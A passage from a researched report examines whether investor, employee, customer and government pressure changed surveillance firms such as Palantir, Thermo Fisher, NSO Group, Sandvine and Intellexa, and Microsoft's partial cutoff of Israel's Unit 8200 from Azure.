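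Keeping shares in order to vote would also have achieved little. Palantir's three founders hold a special class of shares whose voting power adjusts so that together they can control just under half of all votes, even if they sell most of their other stock. If they oppose a resolution with 49.9 percent of the votes, it needs almost every remaining vote to pass. That is a much larger obstacle than Bezos's 16 percent at Amazon.

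Some European public bodies have turned Palantir away. The Swiss magazine Republik reported in December 2025 that Swiss federal agencies had rejected the company at least nine times over seven years. Army experts had warned that the US government might gain access to Swiss data. Police in several German states use Palantir's software, while other states have resisted it. Germany's Constitutional Court ruled in 2023 that laws in Hesse and Hamburg allowing police to analyse data automatically were too broad. Hesse rewrote its law and kept the software.

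The Swiss agencies had never been Palantir's clients, so their decisions were not strictly customer defections. The army objected over who could access the data, and a local supplier could meet that objection while offering the same analysis. The decisions cost Palantir possible income but gave it no reason to change its work for ICE.

Palantir's revenue grew from about $740 million in 2019 to about $4.5 billion in 2025. In August 2025 the US Army signed an agreement that lets it buy up to $10 billion of Palantir's software and services over ten years. Even if Storebrand's sale, the Swiss refusals and the lost staff had together cost the company $100 million a year, which is probably far too high, that would be about 2 percent of its 2025 revenue. The contested sales are also Palantir's core business, and it has refused to concede, as the concession rule predicts.

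### Thermo Fisher's DNA kits

Thermo Fisher Scientific, an American maker of laboratory equipment, gave up sales. Its human identification kits copy about 20 short stretches of DNA that vary in length between people. A machine measures those lengths to produce a profile that police can match to DNA from a crime scene or a relative. Human Rights Watch reported in 2017 that authorities in Xinjiang, the Chinese region where the government has detained Uyghurs en masse, were collecting DNA from residents aged 12 to 65.

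In February 2019, after more than a year of pressure from American officials and human rights groups, the company said it would stop selling the kits in Xinjiang. No law yet required it to stop, but the Commerce Department put Xinjiang's police on the Entity List eight months later, so the sales it gave up would soon have needed a licence.

Thermo Fisher kept selling in Tibet, where Human Rights Watch reported in 2022 that police were collecting DNA from whole villages, including young children. Shareholders including Azzad Asset Management, a faith-based American investment firm, urged the company to stop, and members of Congress also wrote to it. Thermo Fisher at first defended the Tibetan sales as consistent with ordinary police work. It ended them by the end of 2023, and Axios reported the decision in January 2024. The company attributed the decision to "a number of factors", so it is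 unclear how much the investors influenced it.

Investors had better conditions here than at Palantir. Kits for one sparsely populated region must have been a tiny share of the company's more than $40 billion in annual sales, so conceding cost it almost nothing. The shareholders also kept their shares and asked for something specific. Their success is weak evidence of what they could have won if the sales had been important to the company.

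Thermo Fisher's ban on sales in Xinjiang did not stop the police there from getting its equipment. In 2021 the New York Times found procurement records showing that Chinese firms were still buying Thermo Fisher products and reselling them to the region's police. Polaroid's distributor had got around Polaroid's ban on government sales in much the same way. Chinese manufacturers also make DNA kits, so a complete cut-off would have delayed the police but not stopped them. Thermo Fisher's machines were harder to replace than its kits, but a laboratory that already owned a machine could keep running it.

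## What changed the spyware and interception firms: lost customers, lost investors or trade restrictions?

Spyware firms sell to governments, which are usually the ones accused of abusing the product, so hardly any customers object on principle. Investors left NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the phone-hacking tool Pegasus, but each new owner kept selling the same tool. A US trade restriction hurt NSO more but didn't change what it sells. Sandvine, a Canadian network-equipment firm with many ordinary customers, left dozens of countries within months of the same restriction.

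### Why the buyers rarely walk out

NSO's Pegasus spyware gets into a phone without its owner's knowledge, sometimes through a "zero-click" attack that doesn't need her to tap on anything. The operator can then read her messages, follow her movements and switch on the microphone and camera. Encrypted apps don't protect her, because Pegasus reads the messages on the phone itself. NSO says its clients use Pegasus against criminals and terrorists, but they can use the same product against a rival politician.

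The Polish state, which had bought Pegasus, turned against the way it had been used only after voters had replaced the government responsible. Starks (2026), in *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping*, reports that prosecutors charged nine people the week the article was published over the previous government's use of Pegasus. The justice minister said that the former national prosecutor had received weekly reports on the private conversations of Roman Giertych, a lawyer and politician, including matters covered by legal privilege. In Hungary, where the accused government was still in office, prosecutors dropped their investigation in June 2022, according to Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto that examines hacked phones.

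Governments do have one selfish reason to leave, the fear that the supplier can see what they collect. Tusk alleged that NSO "had full access" to the Polish intercepts. NSO has always denied having such access, but Amnesty International told Starks that NSO runs the infrastructure that delivers Pegasus and monitors customers' systems. A government that left for this reason would be protecting its own secrets, as the Swiss army was when it objected to Palantir, and might buy a tool it could run without the supplier.

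The FBI may be the closest example of a customer defecting. It bought a Pegasus licence in 2019, tested the tool and seriously considered using it, then decided against it in 2021. NSO lost the most valuable reference customer it could have had. But the FBI had never used Pegasus in an investigation and made the decision in private, so it's hard to say how much the abuses elsewhere influenced it.

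### The clients NSO says it cut off

NSO sometimes drops customers. Its own reports, summarised in TechCrunch's *Critics pan spyware maker NSO's transparency claims* and Villpress' *NSO Group's 2025 Transparency Report Draws Criticism*, are the main source for how often.

| Period covered | Clients NSO says it cut off | Money NSO says it gave up |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 to 2021 | Five disconnected after misuse investigations, and five more dropped over human rights concerns | More than $100 million, from the five disconnected |
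| 2022 and 2023 | Six suspended or terminated | $57 million |
| 2024 | One terminated, after three investigations | More than $20 million of new business refused |
| 2025 | No figure | No figure |

An insider gave a higher estimate for the early years in Bloomberg's *NSO Group burned up most of its cash to shift away from Pegasus* (2021). NSO had reportedly shut off at least seven customers since 2019 whose contracts were worth $80 million to $100 million a year. If the insider was right, NSO gave up the equivalent of at least a third of its 2020 revenue of about $243 million, far more than Amazon or Microsoft gave up over face recognition.

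Nobody outside NSO can verify its customer cut-offs, because the company has never named the customers involved. It is also unclear what prompted the investigations. According to the Jerusalem Post, NSO's 2021 report said the company was "unable to monitor immediate use" of its products. If that is true, NSO could learn of most abuses only when a researcher or journalist exposed them, so its cut-offs reflect how much outsiders found. If Amnesty is right that NSO monitors customers' systems, the company could have acted much sooner.

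NSO cancelled its Saudi contracts after Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018, but the New York Times reported in 2021 that NSO had restored them within months, with the Israeli government's encouragement.

The Dubai case led to a firmer change. In 2021, a High Court judge in London found that agents of Dubai's ruler had used Pegasus on the phones of his former wife and her lawyers during a custody dispute. NSO ended the contract and, according to the Guardian, altered Pegasus so that no client could use it against British phone numbers. This product change protects people in a country whose government could make trouble for NSO, but it does nothing for journalists in Mexico or Morocco.

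NSO's January 2026 report omitted the number of clients dropped, the revenue lost and the total number of customers, figures that earlier editions had always included. It promoted NSO's part in the Pall Mall Process, a British and French initiative to limit the misuse of hacking tools. British and French officials replied that they had never invited the company and that it had only answered a public consultation. NSO was trying to enter the American market at the time, so it had a strong incentive to publish good figures if it had them. Most likely, either the figures were poor or its new owners saw more risk than benefit in publishing them.

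### Five owners and one product

In February 2019 Novalpina Capital, a London private equity firm, joined NSO's founders in buying the company at a valuation of about $1 billion. The buyers borrowed roughly half of that. Novalpina's fund held money from Oregon's public employees, the Alaska Permanent Fund and several British local government pension schemes, so pension savers indirectly owned part of NSO, most of them without knowing it.

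These investors had little access to either of Hirschman's options, exit and voice. They had committed their money for years, so they couldn't sell as a Palantir shareholder can, and the fund's manager, Novalpina, made the decisions about NSO. Novalpina promised to bring the company into line with United Nations human rights standards, and NSO adopted a human rights policy in September 2019. Amnesty International (2021) could not establish whether the internal audits promised in that policy had begun.

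The pension funds finally used their power in July 2021, when the fund's investors removed Novalpina as manager. The same month, a group of newspapers published the Pegasus Project, an investigation based on a leaked list of phone numbers that NSO's clients had apparently selected. But the trigger for the removal was a quarrel among Novalpina's partners that had started earlier, not an investor revolt over spyware.

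The fund's new manager, the consultancy Berkeley Research Group, was more cautious about sales. The Financial Times reported in 2022 that creditors including Credit Suisse had complained that the manager was stopping NSO from winning new customers. NSO owed them about $500 million and could repay them only by selling Pegasus.

The theory that investors can change a firm by raising its cost of finance should apply well to a private company with few backers. NSO lost most of its access to money, but its existing lenders then wanted it to sell more of the contested product.

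The lenders took over the shares, and by early 2023 a Luxembourg company controlled by Omri Lavie, one of the founders, had become the majority owner. In October 2025 NSO confirmed that American investors had bought control for what it described as tens of millions of dollars. Robert Simonds, a Hollywood producer, led the group. Lavie left, and the chief executive, Yaron Shohat, stepped down early in 2026. Investors who bought NSO's shares in 2019 lost nearly all of what they paid.

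NSO came close to changing its product once. Bloomberg reported that in 2021 NSO spent heavily on drone-monitoring technology and a data-analysis platform, which executives were pitching to two American funds as the company's future. If either fund had backed that plan, investors could have claimed credit for moving NSO out of spyware. But *Meta alleges NSO violated spyware injunction with new WhatsApp attacks* quotes a court filing in which NSO said that Pegasus made up all of its sales in 2025, after a decade of ownership changes from the American firm Francisco Partners to Simonds's group.

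### What the Entity List did to NSO

The Commerce Department put NSO and Candiru, another Israeli spyware firm, on the Entity List in November 2021, as Techdirt's *Israeli Malware Merchants NSO Group, Candiru Added To Commerce Department Export Blacklist* (2021) reported. The listing restricts what American firms can supply to NSO but doesn't stop a foreign government from buying Pegasus, so most of the damage had to come indirectly, through suppliers, lenders and possible buyers who no longer wanted to deal with the company.

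The credit rating agency Moody's warned within weeks that NSO might default. In the summer of 2022, the American defence contractor L3Harris ended talks to buy NSO's technology after the White House objected. That August, NSO cut about 100 of its 750 staff, and Shalev Hulio, a founder, resigned as chief executive. The company said it would focus on NATO countries. At the WhatsApp trial in 2025, executives testified that NSO's parent company had lost $9 million in 2023 and $12 million in 2024, and had about $5 million in the bank.

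The listing was not the only cause. NSO had already spent most of its cash in 2021, according to Bloomberg, and Amazon's cloud business had closed accounts linked to NSO that July, four months before the US government acted. Israel also tightened its own rules. Its defence ministry licenses every export of Pegasus, and the Israeli newspaper Calcalist reported in November 2021 that the ministry had cut the list of countries approved for such exports from 102 to 37, leaving out Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Mexico and Morocco. That cut probably cost NSO more sales than any American rule. The US government may still be largely responsible for it, because Israel acted weeks after the listing and wanted to repair relations.

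The listing did not stop Pegasus attacks on the kind of people it was meant to protect. Satter (2026), in *Researchers say EU lawmaker who investigated surveillance was hacked by Israeli spyware*, reports Citizen Lab's finding that the Greek politician Stelios Kouloglou was hacked at least three times between October 2022 and March 2023, while he was serving on the European Parliament committee investigating Pegasus. Amnesty found that two Serbian journalists had received Pegasus links in February 2025.

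The listing changed NSO's political activity most. Panagiotopoulos (2026), in *Will NSO’s US Lobbying Pay Off Under Trump?*, traced at least $7.6 million in lobbying fees between 2020 and 2024, and found that NSO had reportedly hired more than 15 lobbying, law and public relations firms since 2018. NSO tried to get its case raised when President Biden met the Israeli prime minister in July 2022. In May 2025, officials of President Trump's National Security Council turned its lobbyists away.

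In November 2025 NSO appointed David Friedman, Trump's former bankruptcy lawyer and ambassador to Israel, as its chairman. Friedman promised to use his ties to the administration to win American police forces as customers.

The sale to Americans may serve the same purpose. Panagiotopoulos points out that the Entity List covers only foreign companies, so an American corporate structure could make the listing redundant. The purchase alone didn't achieve this, because NSO still operated from Israel and was still on the list in June 2026. If the plan works, NSO will have escaped the listing by becoming American, without changing the conduct that the rule was intended to change.

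### The WhatsApp damages and the injunction

Reports of what NSO owes WhatsApp range from about $4 million to more than $167 million because they describe different stages of one case. WhatsApp sued in 2019 after NSO used WhatsApp's servers to attack about 1,400 users. In May 2025 a jury awarded $444,719 in compensation and $167,254,000 in punitive damages. Amnesty International's *Global* (2025) called that total "a momentous win".

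The total stood for five months, until Judge Phyllis Hamilton reduced it in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Motion for Permanent Injunction, Motion for Remittitur or New Trial* (2025). The jury's punitive award was 376 times the compensation. Under the precedents she applied, a ratio above nine to one requires "particularly egregious" conduct, and she thought courts had seen too few smartphone surveillance cases to say whether this one qualified. She therefore set the punitive damages at nine times the compensation, or $4,002,471. With the compensation, the new total is $4,447,190, the figure in Mealey's *Stay Of Injunction Pending Appeal Denied In Meta Fraud Suit* (2025). Reports of "$4 million" leave out the compensation or round the total down.

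The smaller damages award is unlikely to deter anyone. CTech's *Inside NSO's WhatsApp hack* put NSO's profit from the WhatsApp flaw at $40 million, and the award is about 11 percent of that.

The injunction mattered more to NSO than the damages did. It bars NSO from creating WhatsApp accounts, building software that interacts with the app or collecting data from it, and requires it to destroy the code it had already written. NSO told the court that the order could put it out of business while its competitors faced no such limits, according to CyberScoop's *NSO Group argues WhatsApp injunction threatens existence, future U.S. government work*. Judge Hamilton refused to suspend the order during the appeal, apart from a pause of up to 45 days (Smalley, *Judge rules that NSO cannot continue to install spyware via WhatsApp*).

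The order has large gaps, though. It covers only WhatsApp, not Meta's other services, because the evidence concerned only WhatsApp. It also exempts NSO's foreign government clients, who weren't parties to the case. A client can therefore still use Pegasus against phones through another app.

Enforcing the court order has been harder still. The Straits Times' *Meta takes legal action against Israeli spyware firm NSO* (2026) reported that in June 2026 Meta, WhatsApp's owner, accused NSO of trying to trick WhatsApp users into opening malicious links and asked for a contempt ruling. WhatsApp's evidence came from one engineer, who said that 23 new accounts resembled earlier NSO test accounts. He withheld the details of how he knew because publishing them would show spyware makers how to avoid detection.

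Hamilton ruled in October that this was not clear and convincing proof. The judge said WhatsApp "took a calculated risk" by limiting its evidence (Smalley, 2026, *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*). Apple had dropped its own suit against NSO in 2024 because it feared exposing the same kind of information. Natalia Krapiva of the digital rights group Access Now told Smalley that demanding such disclosures would let the whole industry act with impunity.

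Her objection is serious, but a court can hardly punish a company on evidence it isn't allowed to examine. A judge could review the technical details in private, with only NSO's outside lawyers and experts present. Without a procedure like that, the injunction will be enforceable only where NSO carelessly leaves evidence that WhatsApp can safely publish.

### Sandvine in 2020 and 2024

Sandvine is a rare case where two kinds of pressure on one firm can be compared. It sells equipment for deep packet inspection, which examines internet traffic as it crosses a network and sorts it by type. Telecoms companies use the equipment to keep video calls smooth, but a government can also use it to block websites or redirect a target's browser to a page that infects their phone.

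Belarus blocked much of the internet in August 2020, when crowds protested against a rigged presidential election. Bloomberg reported that the authorities had used Sandvine's equipment. A Sandvine executive first told staff that the company didn't want to play world police. But criticism grew, including from American politicians, and Sandvine cancelled its Belarus contract in mid-September, about five weeks after the blocking began.

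Sandvine kept its other authoritarian clients. In September 2023 Citizen Lab reported that someone had used Sandvine equipment on an Egyptian network to try to install Predator, a rival of the spyware Pegasus, on the phone of Ahmed Eltantawy, who was planning to run for president.

The Commerce Department put Sandvine on the Entity List in February 2024. By October the company had left 32 non-democratic countries and was leaving 24 more, and the department removed it from the list (Freifeld and Shepardson, 2024, *US removes Sandvine from trade restriction list after corporate reforms*). A Commerce official called this "a clear example" of how the list could shape companies' behaviour. Sandvine announced that it would sell only in democracies, under new owners and managers. The company, now called AppLogic Networks, still publishes that statement.

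| | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure | Press reports, public criticism, politicians' questions | Entity List entry |
| Time to respond | About five weeks | About eight months |
| Concession | One country's contract | 32 countries left, 24 more in progress |

The comparison is imperfect because Sandvine's critics had four more years of evidence by 2024, and the later exits happened alongside a change of owner. Access Now's *Proceed with caution* (2024) says that investors led that change. But investors had known about Egypt and Belarus for years, and they acted once the listing had cut the company off from American technology. The state's pressure probably reached Sandvine through its investors.

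This also helps to explain why the list worked so much better on Sandvine than on NSO. Sandvine could lose its sales in 56 countries and still sell to phone companies in the United States, Europe and Japan, so its backers had a business worth saving, while NSO's lenders had only Pegasus. The difference is also consistent with the concession rule, since the contested sales were only part of Sandvine's income but all of NSO's.

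Access Now welcomed the reforms but doubted they would last. The department had removed Sandvine from the list about a month after the company described its changes in a press release. Access Now wanted a probation period, a public list of the governments Sandvine had dropped, and confirmation that service in Egypt had ended by the promised date of 31 March 2025. It also asked the company to disable equipment that stays in a network after the contract ends. Cancelling a contract stops updates and repairs, but an installed machine may keep filtering for years, much as Polaroid's cameras kept working in South Africa.

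Selling only to democracies is an imperfect safeguard too, since Poland, Spain and Greece are democracies that have had spyware scandals. A sensible rule would also require Sandvine to monitor its remaining clients for misuse. Sandvine has promised to do this, but outsiders can't easily check whether it does.

### Paragon, Cellebrite and Intellexa

Paragon, an Israeli firm that presented itself as the ethical alternative to NSO, gave up a democratic client, Italy. In January 2025 WhatsApp told about 90 people that someone had targeted them with Paragon's spyware, Graphite. They included the editor of an Italian news site and activists who rescue migrants at sea. Paragon ended its Italian contracts within weeks and later said that Italy had refused its help in finding out whether officials had spied on the editor. An Italian parliamentary committee concluded that the security services had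 lawfully monitored some of the activists, and found no sign that they had targeted the editor.

The timing suggests that exposure caused the break. Paragon also had larger deals to protect. An American investment firm had just agreed to buy it for at least $500 million, and ICE had signed a $2 million contract with it. Italian agencies could turn to several domestic spyware makers, so they could still use spyware after losing Paragon's.

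Cellebrite, a Nasdaq-listed company, makes tools that unlock phones police already hold. In December 2024 Amnesty reported that Serbian authorities had used them on the phones of journalists and activists, then installed locally made spyware called NoviSpy while holding the phones. Cellebrite suspended some Serbian customers about ten weeks later. Most of its business is with police in richer countries, so the suspension cost it little revenue.

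It may have had more effect than its size suggests, because NoviSpy needed an unlocked phone and Cellebrite's tool did the unlocking. A state that can write its own spyware may still depend on imported technology for the harder step of unlocking phones.

Intellexa, the group of companies behind the Predator spyware, faced heavier government pressure than the others. The United States put several of the group's companies on the Entity List in July 2023, then in 2024 imposed financial sanctions on its founder, Tal Dilian, and several associates. These sanctions freeze their American assets and bar Americans from doing business with them, so banks elsewhere tend to avoid them too.

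The security company Recorded Future saw activity linked to Predator fall after these measures and later revive on new infrastructure. The sanctions evidently raised Intellexa's costs but did not shut it down. Starks also recalls a 2025 Amnesty investigation that found signs that Intellexa could access its customers' systems remotely. If so, it could have seen abuses as they happened, yet it kept serving those customers.

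### Did the abuses move to other suppliers?

Spyware buyers have plenty of vendors to choose from. *Mythical Beasts and where to find them* (Messieh, 2024) maps 435 connected entities in 42 countries, and the Atlantic Council's later count passed 500. Some of that rise will reflect better research, and the count includes investors and holding companies as well as makers, but a shortage of sellers still seems unlikely.

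Individual cases suggest that governments replace suppliers that leave. The Saudi government had also bought spyware from QuaDream, a smaller Israeli firm, according to Reuters. Egypt's opposition was targeted with Predator spyware. In Serbia, journalists received Pegasus links in the same month that Cellebrite suspended its customers there. None of these cases proves substitution, because governments often buy several tools at once and may have bought the second before the first supplier left.

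Hacking methods also spread without a sale. Google reported in 2024 that Russian state-backed hackers had used techniques identical or very similar to ones that NSO and Intellexa had used earlier. Restricting a vendor doesn't stop other people from using methods they have already copied.

Some suppliers have disappeared without an obvious successor. QuaDream shut down in 2023, soon after Citizen Lab and Microsoft exposed its spyware, and the Israeli press reported that export restrictions had already cost it sales. A tool that breaks into fully updated phones is expensive to build and stops working whenever Apple or Google repairs the flaw it relies on. A police force that loses Pegasus may have to use spyware that works only if the victim taps a link, and more of its intended victims will then escape.

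No one knows whether the total amount of abuse has fallen. Researchers find infections on phones that people bring to them, and those people tend to be journalists and activists who already suspect something. A fall in discoveries could mean fewer attacks or better concealment. NSO's complaint that its rivals face no injunction is self-serving, but its clients would probably move to those rivals.

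### When the state relents

The Entity List works only if officials are willing to use it. Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reports that an interagency panel had approved adding more than 100 Chinese companies, including the AI developer DeepSeek, and that the Trump administration held back to avoid friction with Beijing. Trade diplomacy had become more important, although the case against the companies hadn't changed.

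Spyware firms have benefited from similar decisions. In December 2025 the Treasury lifted its sanctions on three people linked to Intellexa, saying that they had taken steps to separate themselves from the group. Senate Democrats protested. If the three had left, lifting the sanctions was how the system is supposed to work, because a penalty that never ends gives people no reason to leave a sanctioned firm. But the Treasury published little evidence, and Amnesty had released its findings about Intellexa's remote access only weeks earlier.

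Paragon's American contract followed a similar course. The Biden administration paused it in 2024 to check it against a 2023 executive order that restricts federal agencies' use of commercial spyware. ICE revived the contract in August 2025, while the order was still in force. According to Panagiotopoulos, the White House reportedly didn't plan to rescind the order, so the same rule led to a different result under different officials.

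NSO has reason to hope for the same treatment, though it had not received it by summer 2026. It spent about $1.5 million a year on lobbying between 2020 and 2024. An NSO executive testified at the WhatsApp trial that a government client pays $3 million to $30 million for Pegasus. One new American police or intelligence contract could therefore pay for several years of lobbying, while giving up Pegasus would cost the company all its sales.

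## Why did Microsoft cut off an Israeli intelligence unit, and did that stop the surveillance?

In September 2025, Microsoft stopped supplying some cloud storage and AI services to Unit 8200, the Israeli army's electronic intelligence unit, an easier choice than the one NSO faced. Journalists had revealed that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers, and the company's terms already forbade mass surveillance of civilians. The unit reportedly planned to move the recordings to Amazon, so the decision probably did little to stop the surveillance.

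### A year of protest and one reassuring review

Microsoft employees founded No Azure for Apartheid in 2024, according to The National (2026). The group, named after Microsoft's cloud computing platform, wanted the company to cut its ties to Israel and pay reparations to Palestinians. That October, Microsoft fired two members hours after they held an unauthorised lunchtime vigil at its headquarters for Palestinians killed in Gaza (O'Brien, 2024). It fired two more protesters after one of them interrupted a speech at its 50th anniversary celebration in April 2025.

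Early in 2025 the Associated Press reported that the Israeli military was using Azure to transcribe and translate intelligence gathered through mass surveillance. The military could then cross-check the results with its own AI systems, which help select targets. Microsoft reviewed the matter internally and hired an outside firm to investigate further. In May, Microsoft (2025) said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's Defence Ministry had broken its terms. It acknowledged that it couldn't see what customers did on their own servers or on other companies' clouds.

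The Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call published their investigation of Unit 8200 on 6 August. According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, the unit had previously kept the calls of tens of thousands of people it considered suspects, and Azure let it keep the calls of millions. Leaked Microsoft documents suggested that by July the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes of data on servers in the Netherlands, or about 200 million hours of audio, but the documents didn't show how much belonged to Unit 8200.

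Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the recordings to plan airstrikes in Gaza. Others said the project had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks. The army replied that Microsoft had never worked with it on storing or processing data.

Microsoft said it had known nothing about the surveillance. On 15 August it hired the law firm Covington & Burling to lead a second review. Later that month protesters occupied the office of Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and police arrested seven people. Microsoft fired four employees that week, according to The Times of Israel's *Microsoft fires 4 workers for on-site protests over company's ties to Israel*, bringing the dismissals since October 2024 to at least eight.

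### What Microsoft ended and what it kept

On 25 September, Smith told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled "specified" Defence Ministry subscriptions, including some storage and AI services. He didn't name Unit 8200, list the services or give their value. Without opening the ministry's files, the reviewers had searched Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents and emails, and found that the ministry was using Azure storage in the Netherlands and AI services. Smith said this supported "elements" of the Guardian's report, so Microsoft did not confirm all of it.

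Microsoft continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. Its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, which closed the matter in June 2026, shows that it also still supplied the ministry with software, professional services, Azure cloud services and AI translation. Dozens of Israeli army units had bought Microsoft's cloud services, and No Azure for Apartheid complained that the company had disabled "a small subset of services to only one unit" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). On the scale of concessions, this falls just short of ending a contract, because Microsoft kept the client.

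Israeli reporters said Microsoft's cutoff was the first time a major American technology company had openly imposed sanctions on Israel, according to *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025).

### Why the August report worked

Microsoft resisted pressure from its staff for about a year, then acted 50 days after the August report. The Associated Press had published a damaging report months earlier, so press attention alone can't explain why Microsoft acted this time. The August report was more specific. It named one unit, one kind of data and one place where the data was stored, and it described a use that Microsoft's terms prohibited. Microsoft called the new allegations "additional and precise".

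The first review had focused on whether Microsoft's technology had harmed people in Gaza, which the company could hardly establish without seeing the customer's data. Microsoft could much more easily check whether the ministry was storing a great deal of data in the Netherlands, because its own billing records could show that.

Smith thanked the Guardian and said the newspaper's sources had information that Microsoft couldn't get without breaking its privacy promises to customers. That is true of the recordings, but the evidence he cited came from records that Microsoft already held in May. The leaked documents show that Microsoft engineers dealt with the unit daily in 2022, and that in 2023 the company expected the partnership to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years. If the first review had looked for the storage, it should have found it.

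Microsoft could cut off one project for breaching its terms of use without passing judgement on the war or on its other Israeli contracts, which explains why it did so little. The terms had been in place throughout the project, but nobody at Microsoft enforced them until journalists described the breach.

Staff pressure alone had failed partly because it did Microsoft so little harm. The company has more than 200,000 employees, and there is no sign that the dismissals or any resignations delayed a product. The protesters also demanded a complete break with Israel, which Microsoft could refuse by pointing to a review that had cleared it. If they could have proved a breach of its terms in 2024, their case would have been much harder to reject.

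Employees may have mattered more for what they knew than for their protests. The Guardian and its partners relied on leaked internal documents and interviews with 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources. Nobody has shown that the leakers belonged to No Azure for Apartheid, but the August report would have been far weaker without inside information. The protests also helped bring about the May review, since Microsoft's statement began by mentioning employees' concerns. The sit-in at Smith's office came after the second review had started, so at most it made it more awkward for Microsoft to give another reassuring answer.

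In July 2025, 60 investors who together held $80 million in shares also asked Microsoft to review how it monitors customers who misuse its AI. They owned about 0.002 percent of the company, which was then worth nearly $4 trillion, so they couldn't threaten it financially or win a vote. But their request resembled what Microsoft eventually did, and it may have helped managers who already wanted tighter checks.

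The Dutch servers also created a legal risk. In 2022 Israel's Justice Ministry warned that French and German laws on human rights in supply chains could lead to orders restricting cloud services to Israel, and that the Netherlands was preparing a similar law. Microsoft never gave this as a reason, though a company worried about lawsuits might prefer not to say so. Legal worry may have made Microsoft quicker to drop this project, but it does not seem to have led the company to remove Israeli military work from its Dutch servers. In December 2026 two campaign groups asked the Dutch data protection regulator to investigate Microsoft for hosting parts of Al Munasseq, an app Palestinians must use to request Israeli permits for work or medical care, according to Anadolu's *Rights groups accuse Microsoft of facilitating Israeli ‘apartheid’ via military permit app*.

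The concession also cost Microsoft little, as the concession rule predicts. If the partnership was worth $300 million over five years, a figure chosen for illustration, Microsoft gave up $60 million a year, or roughly 0.02 percent of its annual revenue of about $280 billion.

### Where the recordings went

Berger reports that Israeli military officials told local newspapers Unit 8200 had expected the decision and backed up its data, and that the army had lost no operational capability. Officials would probably say this whether or not it was true. But intelligence sources told the Guardian that the unit planned to move the recordings to Amazon's cloud service, Amazon Web Services. Amazon said it doesn't discuss its relationships with customers without their consent and can't see their workloads. Nobody has publicly confirmed that the recordings were moved there, and Microsoft's 2026 summary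 attributes the plan only to press reports.

If the move took a month and the project would otherwise have run for five years, Microsoft's decision prevented less than 2 percent of the use. The true figure could be higher, because Microsoft's engineers had built a customised, separate area of Azure for the unit, and a new supplier might need much longer than a month to reproduce it. The unit also lost some AI services, and nobody outside it knows what it used instead.

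The unit might not have needed another cloud company. One source told +972 that buying servers would have cost it much less than moving to Azure, but other sources said the collection was too big for military servers alone. If the first source was right, a vendor's refusal could at most have delayed the project.

### Microsoft's Israeli business after the decision

In May 2026 the head of Microsoft's Israeli sales office, Alon Haimovich, left after four years. Microsoft's *Israel Subsidiary Leadership Changes* (2026) said he was starting "a new professional path". But *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*, in the Israeli business daily Globes, reported that he left after global managers had investigated the office's work with the Defence Ministry, and that Microsoft France took over running the office. The Jerusalem Post, which carried the same report, added that several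 managers responsible for governance had also left.

No Azure for Apartheid accused Microsoft of hiding its own conduct, but the Electronic Frontier Foundation saw the departure as a sign that a company can be held, at least partly, to its own human rights standards. The foundation's argument is reasonable, but it doesn't settle who at Microsoft knew what the project was for. An intelligence source had told +972 that executives in the Israeli office could easily guess its purpose. The leaked documents record that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, met the unit's commander in 2021 and called the partnership "critical". Microsoft says the meeting concerned cybersecurity and that Nadella attended for only ten minutes.

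Israel then began to move defence work away from Microsoft. The news agency JNS, drawing on the Globes story, reported that Israel had already moved some defence cloud systems to Amazon and Google, and that the Defence Ministry would probably renew key Microsoft contracts later in 2026 but on a smaller scale. In August, Gilad (2026) wrote in a Hebrew commentary for Globes that Microsoft was appointing a new Israeli head while struggling to keep government and defence customers. The concession therefore cost Microsoft more than the income from one project, although the total is still small for the company.

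Microsoft also promised to change how it handles sensitive customers, partly on Covington's advice. It is:

- strengthening the human rights review that it carries out before signing national security contracts;
- re-examining how it manages employees' security clearances in some countries outside the United States;
- reviewing its policies periodically, including when a project or a political situation changes;
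- giving employees more guidance on acceptable use and when to raise a question;
- letting employees report concerns about how customers use its technology, anonymously if they wish.

The work on clearances may prove the most important. An Israeli employee with a clearance may know what a military client is doing and be forbidden to tell headquarters, which would leave the company unable to enforce its own terms. This explanation isn't in the summary, but it would account for why a review of one storage project led to clearance rules.

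Outsiders have little way to check the changes. Microsoft published no criteria for refusing a contract and no count of contracts refused. The Decoder pointed out that nobody had examined the contents of the military's data, and that the summary left out the staff departures in Israel. The reporting channel might alert managers to a breach sooner, or it might keep complaints inside the company that would otherwise have reached a journalist.

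Campaigners wanted Microsoft to go further. Amnesty International (2025) welcomed the decision but asked Microsoft to investigate all its Israeli contracts. A year after the protest at headquarters, organisers were still calling on the company to cut its ties to the military (KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026)). In December 2026 a coalition of legal groups sent Microsoft and its executives a second formal warning that its contracts were probably contributing to violations of international law (Tech Justice Law's *Microsoft’s Continued Provision of Products and Services* (2026)). The groups are trying to create legal liability that would apply even where Microsoft's terms don't forbid what the client is doing.

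### Project Nimbus

Google and Amazon have faced similar protests over Project Nimbus, the cloud contract they signed with the Israeli government in 2021, but neither is publicly known to have withdrawn any services.

| | Microsoft | Google and Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with Israel | Separate contracts, described by Microsoft as standard commercial ones | One contract worth $1.2 billion |
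| Rules on use | Microsoft's own terms | The contract overrides the companies' terms, according to leaked documents |
| Dismissals over protests | At least eight, 2024 to 2025 | More than 50 at Google in 2024 |
| Known result | Some services to one unit disabled | No services withdrawn |

The Guardian obtained leaked Israeli Finance Ministry documents about the contract, which +972 described in an article republished by The Wire. According to the documents, Google and Amazon may not restrict Israel's use of their services, even if that use breaks their terms or the companies change their policies. If they did, Israel could sue for breach of contract and collect heavy penalties. Israel may use any service as long as it obeys Israeli law, respects copyright and doesn't resell the technology.

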